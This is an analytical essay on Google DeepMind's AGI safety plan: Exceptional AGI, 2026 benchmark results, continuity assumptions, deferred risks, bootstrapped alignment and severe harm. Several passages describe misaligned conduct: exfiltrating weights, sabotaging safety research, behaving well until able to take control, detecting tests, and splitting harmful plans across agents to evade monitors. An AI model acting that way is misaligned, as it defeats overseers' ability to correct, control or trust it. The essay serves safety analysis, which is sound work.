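The strongest AI results of late 2026 are in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove since 1859. The company's AI, Claude, found much of the proof under Alpöge's guidance, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). Because they worked together, the proof doesn't establish a percentile for Claude alone, but almost no human mathematician has a comparable result.

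OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The score means that the model solved 98% of the problems, not that it ranked at the 98th percentile. To find the model's percentile, testers would need scores from a large group of mathematicians on the same problems.

AI systems do much less well on ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. Progress has been very fast. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

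This result can be roughly compared with the levels scheme. By definition, a freelancer at the 99th percentile does better than a randomly chosen colleague about 99% of the time. If the professionals in the index are typical of skilled freelancers, an Exceptional AGI that was equally good at every project would score about 99%. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, so it could have been at that level on at most 42% of the projects (41.3 ÷ 0.99), even if it failed all the others. That is less than half, so on this kind of work it does not reach Level 4 on "most tasks", even on the loosest reading of the phrase.

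Some leading systems are also poor at recognising what they don't know, a metacognitive ability that the levels scheme requires. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported that when GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 59% of the time. A month earlier, the firm's figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

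These rates are hard to compare with the 99th percentile. A system that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate is impressive only if the system also answers many questions correctly. Testers would also need to know how often human specialists guess when they don't know the answer. Still, the large differences between systems suggest that guessing is avoidable in very capable AI.

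### Has anyone placed current systems on the scale?

No one seems to have published a formal test that places a late-2026 system on the levels scheme. The general AI systems in the *Levels of AGI* table are all chatbots from 2023. In June 2026 Genewein and colleagues wrote that AI models were already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. They equate AGI with Level 2, so their assessment puts the models of mid-2026 below that level.

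Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, disagreed and placed the leading models of early 2026 firmly at Level 2 overall. That is an informal judgement in a personal newsletter, so it carries less weight than a measurement would. The disagreement is understandable because, without an agreed list of tasks, one person can emphasise the many things a model does better than most professionals and another the things it can't do.

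The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 led to much bolder claims. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, then declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

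One of Astra's best-known results also depended on the software that testers used to run the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the player has to discover the goal without instructions. According to the AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the test's organisers use for every company's models. With software that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next, it scored 99.9%, the figure that OpenAI published. Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They acknowledge that the same model can then seem more or less intelligent depending on the software around it.

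The organisers also found that Astra needed fewer actions on this test than the median human, but Level 4 requires a comparison with the top 1%.

The available evidence suggests that current systems exceed Level 4 in parts of mathematics but are well below it on much ordinary professional work. This is enough to rule out Exceptional AGI for now, at least for publicly available systems. Whether those systems are at Level 1 or Level 2 depends on which tasks count, and the levels scheme does not settle that.

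### Is AGI too ill-defined to measure?

Some critics think a better test wouldn't settle the matter, because the concept of AGI is too vague. Heidy Khlaaf made this kind of objection to the 2025 safety plan. If nobody agrees on what AGI is, no experiment can show whether a system has reached it, and forecasts of its arrival can't turn out to be wrong.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) develops this objection for definitions based on "human-level" intelligence. People differ greatly in education, culture and access to tools, so "human" doesn't identify one standard of performance. There is also no agreed set of tasks or way to combine the results, and no fixed limit on the time or other resources a person or machine may use. A translator will usually do better with a week to work on a poem than with ten minutes, though both performances are human-level.

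The claims about Astra revived the argument. Johnson, an expert quoted by the Australian Computer Society (ACS) in September 2026, did not believe that Astra was AGI, arguing that no definition was stable enough to judge it by. Walsh, another expert ACS quoted, said that ARC-AGI-3 tests only part of intelligence and that there would probably never be a single test for something general. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article that month, Musser wrote that AI had reached AGI several years earlier by some older definitions but still lacked essential abilities by others.

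The AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains that differences between definitions of AGI matter more than they used to because AI's abilities are so uneven that it could meet one definition many years before another. If AI had improved evenly, as a child does on the way to adulthood, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. She points out that some serious people have already declared AGI achieved, while others think it is a decade or more away.

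Exceptional AGI is less vulnerable to this objection than AGI in general. Its definition specifies the comparison group and how well a system has to do, so testers with enough specialists and a fixed time limit could find out whether a system meets the standard on any single task. They could also show that a system falls short overall, as the freelance projects suggest Fable 5.2 does. Khlaaf's criticism is right about confirming that a system has reached the level, which testers can't yet do because nobody has fixed the list of tasks or the share a system must pass.

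Google's reply to Nolan, that its argument did not depend on a strict definition, concerns using the term to plan rather than to judge whether a system has reached this level. A safety plan needs a rough idea of what to prepare for, but not an exact test for when it has arrived. Engineers can design a barrier for a once-in-a-century flood without knowing exactly how high that flood would be. Similarly, researchers can prepare for a system that outperforms nearly all specialists without deciding whether it must do so on 80% or 95% of tasks.

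This reply works as long as no decision depends on exactly when a system reaches Level 4. The thresholds in the Frontier Safety Framework don't depend on that, but decisions about human oversight might, because developers need to know when people can no longer check a model's work. A percentile would be only an indirect guide to whether people can still check it, since checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Developers could measure this more directly by planting errors in a model's work and counting how many of them specialists find.

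## Why plan for this level, and what is left for later?

Shah and colleagues use Exceptional AGI in two ways. In the introduction to the 2025 approach, they use it as an example of one kind of system readers can picture when the paper discusses misuse or misalignment. In the chapter on timelines, they try to estimate when AI will reach that level. There they also restore the metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills, that the paper's shorter definition leaves out.

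In the timelines chapter, Google DeepMind justifies planning for Level 4 by noting that Morris and colleagues identified it as the threshold at which many concerns about the most severe risks are likely to emerge. This comes closer to a claim that danger begins at Level 4 than anything in the introduction, which makes no such claim. The two passages are compatible if Level 4 is a rough guess at where many dangers would be present together, while particular ones could appear earlier or later.

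### Could it arrive by 2030?

Shah and colleagues use "short timelines" to mean that an Exceptional AGI is developed before the end of this decade. They consider that plausible but give no probability. Clark (2025) made the claim sound firmer in the newsletter issue *Import AI 407*, with the headline "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030".

The paper's evidence is other people's forecasts, including work by the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, three surveys of AI researchers, and forecasts from Metaculus, a website where users estimate the chances of future events.

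| Forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2024 | A machine passes a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029 | 80% (26% in May 2020) |
| Cotra, 2020 | AI has an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution | Median 2052, 15% by 2036 |
| Cotra, 2022 | The same | Median 2040, 15% by 2030 |
| Davidson, 2021 | Programs can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost | 8% by 2036 |
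| Survey, 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2061 |
| Survey, 2022 | The same | 50% by 2060 |
| Survey, 2023 | The same | 50% by 2047 |

None of these forecasts is about Exceptional AGI. The surveys use a stricter standard, because "every task" includes physical work and the machines must also be cheaper than human workers, so Exceptional AGI could arrive well before the dates they give. The Turing test measures whether judges mistake a machine for a person in long interviews, and a system might pass without matching a first-rate chemist or tax lawyer. The table therefore supports little more than a wide range of dates.

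Shah and colleagues also point out that forecasters have done badly at predicting AI. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize, wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Armstrong and Sotala analyzed 95 predictions about AI and found that experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from those of non-experts. Many of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

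The plan should therefore be "anytime", meaning that a company could implement it quickly with today's methods of building AI. This rules out research that might take many years, even if it could eventually offer stronger guarantees.

### Why some risks can wait

Precautions against a technology that doesn't exist yet are based on little evidence. Researchers may spend years on a protection that turns out to be unworkable or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues therefore prepare now for risks from abilities they can foresee, and defer other risks until there is more evidence about how the abilities behind them arise.

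Deferral is safe only if the evidence arrives before the danger does. For this the plan relies on approximate continuity, the assumption that general AI capability makes no large sudden jumps when its inputs grow gradually. The inputs are computing power, data and research effort. Smaller surprises are acceptable on three conditions:

- *Not too large*: a model doesn't go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step.
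- *Not too frequent*: surprises are rare enough for a company to deal with each at reasonable expense.
- *Not too general*: the improvement affects a narrow ability, so the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do.

Part of the argument comes from the history of technology. Grace and colleagues searched for sudden leaps and found several that equalled more than a century of earlier progress, but concluded such leaps were rare. Large research fields divide into many smaller problems, and after a breakthrough on one, the others usually still hold up progress.

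AI progress has also been fairly smooth when averaged over many tasks. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power needed to train the model. Progress on single tasks is less smooth, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance-level accuracy to more than 90% correct in one step. Their two examples, GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test of judging past bets, each followed a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training computation.

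Some apparent jumps come from scoring only the whole task, which can make steady progress on the individual steps look sudden. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is only partly reassuring. People usually care whether the whole task succeeds. A cyberattack that needs ten steps does its damage when all ten work, so the leap in success still matters to the victim. Researchers may also discover only after the leap which gradual measure would have predicted it.

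The argument has another gap. Someone outside the company might find a much better way to use a model already on sale, for example by connecting it to new software. Many users would then gain abilities that never went through safety testing, even though the model itself had not changed.

In his April 2025 review *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called continuity an unsafe assumption. He thought GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already been fairly discontinuous jumps, at least to outsiders. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter who called the plan "our approach" replied that these jumps were "firmly within our definition of continuity" and that the plan should handle larger ones. A new release can look like a leap to users even when the developer has watched it improve gradually. The commenter also accepted that continuous progress can be very fast, and that the assumption could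 be wrong.

The reply defends continuity by making it a weak claim. If the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 counts as continuous, the developer may get some warning while the public and any government that learns about models at release get very little.

### What if progress speeds up?

Approximate continuity relates capability to inputs and sets no limit on progress per year. Research effort is one of those inputs, and it can grow enormously in a short time if AI systems take over AI research. Capability could then rise sharply within months and still be consistent with approximate continuity. Shah and colleagues think this kind of accelerating progress is plausible.

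They explain the possibility with a model from economics. *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *I* is the research effort that goes into improving it:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. On the right, θ is a constant, β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the software improves, and λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *c*. Effort becomes I = c × A, because more efficient software gets more research out of the same machines. Substituting this gives:

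dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

As the software improves, the growth rate keeps rising if the ratio λ/β is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

Erdil and colleagues estimated the ratio at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. That is little more than one standard error below 1, so it doesn't rule out runaway growth. For four other areas of software, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model ignores the computing power that experiments need, which makes growth look too fast, but it also keeps the number of computers fixed, which makes growth look too slow.

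If AI progress sped up, researchers would have less warning of the dangers they had left for later. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) estimates that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Suppose researchers can recognise a danger when it is still a hundredfold increase in effective compute away. They would have two years to prepare at the present rate, but about ten weeks if the same growth took a tenth of the time.

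Shah and colleagues would respond by using AI to speed up safety research as well. They expect both kinds of research to accelerate at similar rates at first, because they share many tasks, such as running experiments and building datasets. They can't predict which would benefit more later on, and they defer that question too. This is a serious gap, because the argument for deferral depends on safety research keeping up, and faster computers don't speed up some of the work that requires, such as agreeing on a law.

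### What the plan covers

Four kinds of ability are within the plan's scope:

- *Conversation and reasoning.* Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Shah and colleagues treat them as more capable chatbots with similar risks. Such a model could also help with monitoring, by examining outputs that a cheap filter finds suspicious before a person has to look at them.
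- *Acting as an agent.* Tools bring new dangers. A misaligned system could copy its own weights out of the company more easily if it had software for scanning networks. The plan responds with the same oversight and tighter limits on which tools an agent may use.
- *Moderately superhuman ideas and skills.* A system might use concepts that people can't easily understand unaided. AI-assisted judging is meant for this case. Shah and colleagues admit that it faces serious theoretical problems in the worst case and may not work for superintelligence.
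- *AI research of the kind people do.* A misaligned system could sabotage the research it carries out. The plan treats this like any other misalignment.

The plan's scope does not match Level 4 exactly. It includes superhuman concepts, even though these can go beyond anything the top 1% of specialists can do, and it excludes some ways of learning that people use every day.

### Goal drift

A model's goals could change while people are using it. Developers train a model to pursue goals that it represents with the concepts it has at the time. If it later learns enough to reorganise those concepts, the old goals may no longer have a clear meaning. For example, a system trained to look after a company's staff might come to count the company's AI agents as staff too. Its developers would have tested it before this change, and the results might be a poor guide to how it behaves afterwards.

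Shah and colleagues call this goal drift and leave it for later, but they cover a related problem, goal misgeneralisation, in which training gives a model the wrong goal and nobody notices until the model is in a new kind of situation. This fault is already present when training ends, so developers can look for it by testing the model in more varied situations.

Shah and colleagues gave several reasons for thinking goal drift was some way off. Models' reasoning during use seemed much too weak to cause it. Cotra had argued in 2020 that AI would lag behind people for a long time at learning how to learn. The ARC-AGI puzzles, which were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, tested the same skill. Current networks also give up long chains of dependent calculations so that training can run in parallel, which suggested that powerful learning during use might need a new design. Shah and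 colleagues wanted researchers to keep monitoring this ability in case the risk became more plausible.

Low scores on these tests were one reason for waiting, but leading AI systems have since overtaken the average person on some versions, so that reason no longer holds. However, working out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle is far from rebuilding a whole picture of the world, and good scores don't show that a model's goals have changed.

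Other reasons still partly hold. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training, as a clear weakness of today's models, whose weights normally stay fixed during use. They also describe a large research effort to fix this with new kinds of memory and designs that can handle much longer tasks.

The choice of Level 4 raises a more basic difficulty. A system at that level has to learn new skills about as well as the best people do. Genewein and colleagues expect even an AGI at the level of the median person to learn continually from experience. Shah and colleagues list "strong in-context learning that can produce novel concepts" among the abilities their approach doesn't address, and remark that humans already have it. So they defer a risk from an ability that the system they are planning for would probably need. Deferring it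 made sense for the models of 2025 but is hard to justify for an Exceptional AGI.

### AI that improves AI

Shah and colleagues expected AI to speed up AI research by doing what human researchers do, such as writing code and running experiments. They did not expect a system to edit its own weights in the foreseeable future, so they left those risks for later.

The distinction matters for oversight. A research project leaves code and results that someone can inspect, while a direct edit might leave only a very large set of changed numbers. It matters less for speed, because AI can improve its successors without touching its own weights. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways:

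- *Better designs*: AI systems write improved code for the next generation, or help design its chips.
- *Better data*: a model spends extra computation on a problem and reaches a better answer than it would have given at once. Developers then train the next model on such answers. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go through a similar cycle of playing against itself.
- *Better teamwork*: agents specialise and so save resources, which pay for more agents and further specialisation.

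They think a weak form of this process is already under way, and that improvement through data may be too.

Even so, a runaway need not follow. Genewein and colleagues point out that research may get harder as a field matures, so AI could do much of the work and still only keep progress at its old pace. They also expect physical limits to slow any runaway. Large experiments take time, and factories can't produce better chips as quickly as programs can design them.

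### Where does superintelligence begin?

Shah and colleagues take their description of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses the term to mean human-like general intelligence taken to an unimaginable degree. They leave planning for it until later because such a system would probably have dangerous abilities that nobody has thought of yet, and researchers can't design protections against unknown abilities.

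*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., June 2026, since revised) sets a more concrete standard. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it has to finish in a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only 2010 technology, so that they can't win by building an ASI first.

Exceptional AGI falls between the two terms in that report's title:

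| Term | Standard |
|---|---|
| AGI in *From AGI to ASI* | The median person on most cognitive tasks |
| Exceptional AGI | The 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks |
| Level 5 in *Levels of AGI* | Better than every individual human |
| ASI in *From AGI to ASI* | Better than tens of thousands of coordinated experts on virtually all tasks |

Genewein and colleagues have no separate name for a system at the level of human experts. They place it between their two main terms and say it would arguably be "a form of artificial superintelligence". By that looser usage, the system Shah and colleagues plan for is already a kind of superintelligence, although Shah and colleagues defer what they themselves call superintelligence.

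The gap between Exceptional AGI and ASI may also be easier to cross than it looks. A group of 30,000 experts working for ten years does 300,000 years of work. If a company ran 30,000 copies of an Exceptional AGI, each ten times as fast as a person, they would do that much work in one year without any copy becoming more skilled. Genewein and colleagues similarly find it hard to argue that millions or billions of much faster copies of a median-level system would not amount to the step from AGI to ASI.

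Whether the copies would match the experts depends on how well they worked together. If they matched them, superintelligence could follow Exceptional AGI as soon as someone had enough computers, and there would be little time to gather evidence in between.

### One system or many?

The levels scheme rates one system at a time, and most of the plan's protections, such as testing, training and guarding the weights, also apply to a single model. This approach works best if dangerous abilities first appear in the most advanced models, from a small number of large developers. Shah and colleagues say that they assume this.

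They also say it could fail if a dangerous ability came from several components working together, each of them easy to reproduce. If a developer added safeguards to one component, an attacker could build a copy without them. A cyberattack, for instance, might use one program to find weak points, another to write the code and a third to manage the stolen passwords, and each program could pass a safety test on its own.

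Other researchers at Google have taken the idea further. In *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, a talk three weeks after the plan came out, DeepMind research scientist Bullard (2025) argued that the most advanced capabilities may emerge from collectives of agents. Bullard presented "coalitional skill games", a framework for grouping AI systems with different skills to do tasks none could do alone. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the familiar picture of one enormous mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption" and expect a more social form of intelligence.

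The definition of Exceptional AGI is hard to apply to groups of AI systems. For example, fifty narrow systems could each perform at the 99th percentile of specialists in a different field, with a simple program sending each request to the right one. No single system would be general, but the whole collection might qualify as an Exceptional AGI for many purposes, depending on whether testers counted it as one system.

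Genewein and colleagues discuss collectives that go well beyond such a switchboard. A fully automated company, for example, might have aims that differ from those of any agent in it. AI agents can also exchange information much faster than people, so an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, and the company would need fewer layers of management.

It is less clear how much cleverer a group of AI agents would be than its members. Human organisations benefit from people who know different things, whereas many AI agents today are copies of one model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues think that such groups now gain mostly from working in parallel, and they leave open whether near-identical copies can achieve much more. Larger groups also spend more effort on coordination.

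Checking each agent separately may therefore not be enough to ensure safety. DeepMind's proposed monitoring could still catch a harmful step by one agent, but if a harmful plan were divided among thousands of agents, each step might look harmless.

### Is it safe to wait?

Zvi accepts that a company may plan mainly for gradual progress. His main objection to deferral is that people can see a danger coming and still not have enough time to deal with it: "Continuous and expected can still be remarkably fast." If a problem takes ten years to solve, researchers need to start ten years in advance, so two years' warning is too short.

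He also wants Google DeepMind to have at least a rough plan for a sudden jump and to decide beforehand who may stop an experiment, who must, and what happens next, because the pressure to continue would be intense. He thinks the company is an excellent place for long-term safety research, which he doubts universities can do quickly enough. Shah and colleagues agree that this research is worthwhile but leave it out of their main plan. That is reasonable if someone else does the research, but it would be a serious mistake for every developer to leave it out.

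Google DeepMind proposes to align superintelligence through what it calls bootstrapping. It expects automated researchers to overtake human ones before superintelligence arrives. If people can align those automated researchers, the researchers can align the next generation better than people could, and so on. People would then only have to align the first systems that can take over the work, and nobody today would need to know how to align a superintelligence.

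Bootstrapping depends on the plan's first line of defence, training a model to have the right goals, because an aligned model would try its best to align its successor. The second line of defence, treating the model as an untrusted employee, might stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but it can't make the model do good research. The model might even sabotage the work in ways that are hard to detect. So if an Exceptional AGI turns out to be misaligned, the plan has a fallback for preventing severe harm but no comparable one for aligning later models.

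Errors could also build up. If each generation had a 95% chance of aligning the next, the chance of five successes in a row would be about 77%. The odds would be better if later generations could find and repair inherited faults, and worse if a misaligned generation hid them.

Zvi considers alignment research about the worst task to hand to an AI, because no one could trust the result unless the AI were already extremely well aligned. He sees bootstrapping as the core of the plan. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, Rohin Shah has disputed a similar description of Google DeepMind's approach. He compares using AI for alignment research to hiring. A manager wants to hire people more competent than the manager, but has to guard against someone whose work looks good only because the manager can't judge it. Shah accepts that this risk is more severe with AI, but he thinks it would be very misleading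 to say that his safety plan is to hire people and have them do the work.

The comparison fairly describes how the work gets done, but it understates the risk of shared faults. A bad employee has colleagues who were trained elsewhere and may notice the problem. If a laboratory uses thousands of copies of one model, they may all have the same fault.

Shah gave his personal views in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 4 December 2025. In a passage quoted in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, a discussion of the interview, he says his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead and does not aim to know how to align a superintelligence before doing anything else. He expects many problems to become visible early enough for researchers to work on them.

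He also warned that AI systems may at some point become powerful enough to take control from people, and that a misaligned system that knew where that point was could behave well until it had passed it. Its abilities would have grown gradually, as approximate continuity assumes, but its behaviour would have given no sign of the danger. Safety methods would therefore have to keep working in a situation where nobody had been able to test them. Shah doesn't take much comfort from how well today's models behave, because people can still follow most of what they do. He hopes researchers can make progress now on the underlying problems, such as how to oversee a system that knows more than its overseers and how to examine its internal reasoning.

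## What makes a harm severe?

Shah and colleagues define severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity. They exclude harms that happen regularly. A self-driving car crash, for example, is not severe, because fatal crashes of ordinary cars happen all the time. They consider anything that permanently destroys humanity clearly severe, and leave the cases in between for society to judge.

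### Observe and mitigate

For most risks, Shah and colleagues favour releasing a technology in stages, a strategy they call "observe and mitigate". At every stage the company looks for problems through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties (rewards for people who find faults). It then adds stricter protections against those that have occurred. The company takes some precautions at the start, but most of the progress in safety comes later.

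They prefer this because rules made too early can reduce a technology's benefits without making it safer. Their example of successful restraint is the American airline industry. From 1978, the US government removed many of its economic controls on airlines, which let new companies enter the market and compete on fares. Critics feared that competition would lead airlines to spend less on safety, but Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, found that the accident rate of large jet airlines was 36% lower in 1979–87 than in 1970–78.

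That comparison can't show whether deregulation affected safety, because the rate was already falling before 1978. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, re-examined the question with another decade of data. Deaths per passenger mile had kept falling, but accidents per departure had levelled off since 1980. He doubted that deregulation was to blame for the levelling off. Even so, he estimated that deregulation led to 9 to 12 extra deaths in aviation each year, far fewer than the 200 to 300 lives it saved by getting people to fly instead of drive. Shah and colleagues write that deregulation had no adverse effects on safety, which is too strong for flying alone but fair for travel as a whole.

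The example is also more about economic controls than safety rules. In 1978 the government tightened the safety rules for small commuter airlines, including those on pilot training and maintenance. Their accident rate then fell sharply, although Savage attributes much of the drop to newer aircraft. Airline deregulation is therefore good evidence that lifting economic controls can be beneficial, but it gives little support for going slowly on safety rules.

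Aviation shows why an observe-and-mitigate approach can work. According to Savage, US commercial crashes killed about 110 passengers a year in both the early 1950s and the mid-1990s, although the total distance passengers flew had grown almost 35-fold. Crashes were frequent enough to study, and none was so large that the industry could not recover and improve.

### When the first case is too many

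If a disaster leaves no survivors, no one can learn from it. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* that the physicist Edward Teller, at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, raised the fear that a bomb might start a fusion chain reaction in the atmosphere. The scientists could not safely test this with a trial explosion, so they had to rule out the chain reaction by theory.

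In a 1946 version of the calculation, a year after the first test, physicists compared the energy that fusing nitrogen nuclei would release in hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. Wherever they were unsure of a quantity, they assumed the more dangerous value. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, so any such reaction would die out. They still wanted more work done, because few experiments supported the argument.

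AI developers have no comparable equations for what a new model can do or how it will behave. They have to test each model for dangerous abilities and reason about how someone might use those abilities. They can still take precautions, but on weaker evidence than the physicists had.

It is also hard to tell whether a precaution against a rare disaster works. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance each year and a new safeguard halves that. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90% without the safeguard (0.99¹⁰) and 95% with it, so ten years without one is almost no evidence that the safeguard helped. Airlines, by contrast, had enough accidents for researchers to measure a change of 36%.

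### The evidence dilemma

Shah and colleagues call this difficulty the "evidence dilemma", a term from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review written for policymakers. Governments and companies that act early may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared for the danger or find that it is too late to act.

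An early precaution can also do harm. For example, developers might try to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Shah and colleagues note that no one has yet found a reliable way to remove such abilities, and that removing them might damage too many beneficial uses. Medical researchers could lose a helpful tool, while a determined attacker could still find the same information elsewhere.

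Companies faced the dilemma in 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the review's second edition that several of them released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests had not shown that the models would provide such help either, so the safeguards may have been unnecessary, but waiting for conclusive evidence could have allowed an attack.

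The *International AI Safety Report* describes two kinds of policy that may ease the dilemma. Under the first, new evidence of a risk triggers a protection chosen in advance. Under the second, a developer has to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. When the evidence is unclear, the first policy allows the model to be released without the extra protection, while the second prevents its release.

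Both policies need reliable tests, which are becoming harder to run. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Shah and colleagues reduce the problem by deferring work on risks from abilities that are still far off, but they have to act on incomplete evidence for the risks they do address.

### From "extreme risks" to "severe harm"

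Google DeepMind researchers had used a similar category two years earlier. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed testing AI models for the ability and the tendency to cause damage on a very large scale. Three of them, Sebastian Farquhar, Lewis Ho and Allan Dafoe, later worked on the 2025 approach. The 2023 group also included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities.

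They gave a rough scale for an extreme risk. Any one of these would be enough:

- tens of thousands of deaths
- hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage
- serious disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states, a significant decline in the quality of public discourse, or a widespread loss of power by the public, governments and other human-led organisations

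The damage also had to be extremely large "even relative to the scale of deployment". A product with a billion users will play some part in many accidents, and this condition seems meant to keep their total from automatically counting as severe harm.

Shevlane and colleagues had already limited themselves to misuse and misalignment. They left out structural risks because testing a model reveals little about harms that depend mainly on the society around it. They also left out incompetence, roughly what the 2025 approach calls "mistakes", because ordinary tests of accuracy and reliability could deal with it.

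Shah and colleagues kept that scope but changed the definition. They dropped the figures for deaths and money and the examples of social and political disruption, and added the rule that regular harms do not count. They also defined severe harm as an incident, whereas the 2023 scale could apply to damage that built up over many years.

### Testing the definition on five cases

Because of the regularity rule, the 2025 definition does not count the harm from road crashes as severe, despite its scale. Crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). At that rate, 20,000 people die in less than a week, which is enough to reach the 2023 scale. Crashes also cost most countries about 3% of their gross domestic product, WHO estimates in *Road traffic injuries* (2026).

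| Case | Does it happen regularly? | Size of the harm | Is it severe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fatal car crash | Yes | Usually one or a few deaths | No |
| A year of road deaths worldwide | Yes | 1.16 million deaths | No, despite the size |
| A ransomware attack on one hospital | Yes | Local, possibly with some deaths | No |
| A week-long national power failure | No | Depends on the country | Unclear |
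| An engineered pandemic | No | Up to many millions of deaths | Yes, if the disease is deadly enough |

The category excludes road deaths, which number more than a million a year, because it concerns how to prevent a harm. Shah and colleagues stress that other risks matter as well. An "observe and mitigate" approach suits road safety because governments can compare one year with the next, see which measures save lives and adopt them more widely. The rate of road deaths fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, even though the world added more than a billion motor vehicles.

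A ransomware attack locks an organisation's files until it pays. An attack on a hospital can delay treatment, and patients may die as a result. These attacks are common enough that one more, with or without AI, would not count as severe harm.

The answer changes if a criminal uses AI to shut down 5,000 hospitals in one night. Each attack would be familiar, but the combination would be new. Ambulances could not simply take patients to the next hospital, and there would be too few specialists to restore all the systems at once. Whether a harm "happens regularly" therefore depends on how broadly someone describes it. The rule makes sense only if people consider how often events of that size happen, not just how often their parts do.

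A week-long national power failure is rare almost everywhere, so the regularity rule does not exclude it. It also falls far short of destroying humanity, which leaves it in the undefined middle. Under the 2023 scale, its severity depends partly on the size of the country's economy. If the failure halved economic activity in a country that produces $30 trillion a year, about as much as the United States, the loss would be around $290 billion. In a country that produces $300 billion a year, the loss would be around $3 billion, though the failure might be just as hard on the people there. The failure in the smaller country could still meet the scale's threshold if enough people died.

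American law would probably put the power failure in a lower category than a global disaster. Under the U.S. Code, an incident with a sustained national impact can be a "catastrophic incident", while a "global catastrophic risk" has to threaten civilization worldwide. Shah and colleagues do not draw this distinction. They give a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as an example of misuse, but the example alone doesn't show how large such an attack would have to be to count as severe.

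An engineered pandemic is the clearest of the five cases. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) cites a severe pandemic, natural or deliberately engineered, as an example of a biological event that could harm "the human species as a whole". But an engineered virus that spread around the world and caused only mild colds would not do severe harm.

A literal reading of the regularity rule could exclude deadly pandemics from severe harm because pandemics have recurred throughout history, yet a deadly one is hardly an ordinary harm. It would also exclude AI-assisted attacks if they began to kill 50,000 people every year, just as they became most urgent. A better reading is that a harm is not severe if, before AI, people already lived with the same kind of harm on a similar scale.

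### Harms without an incident

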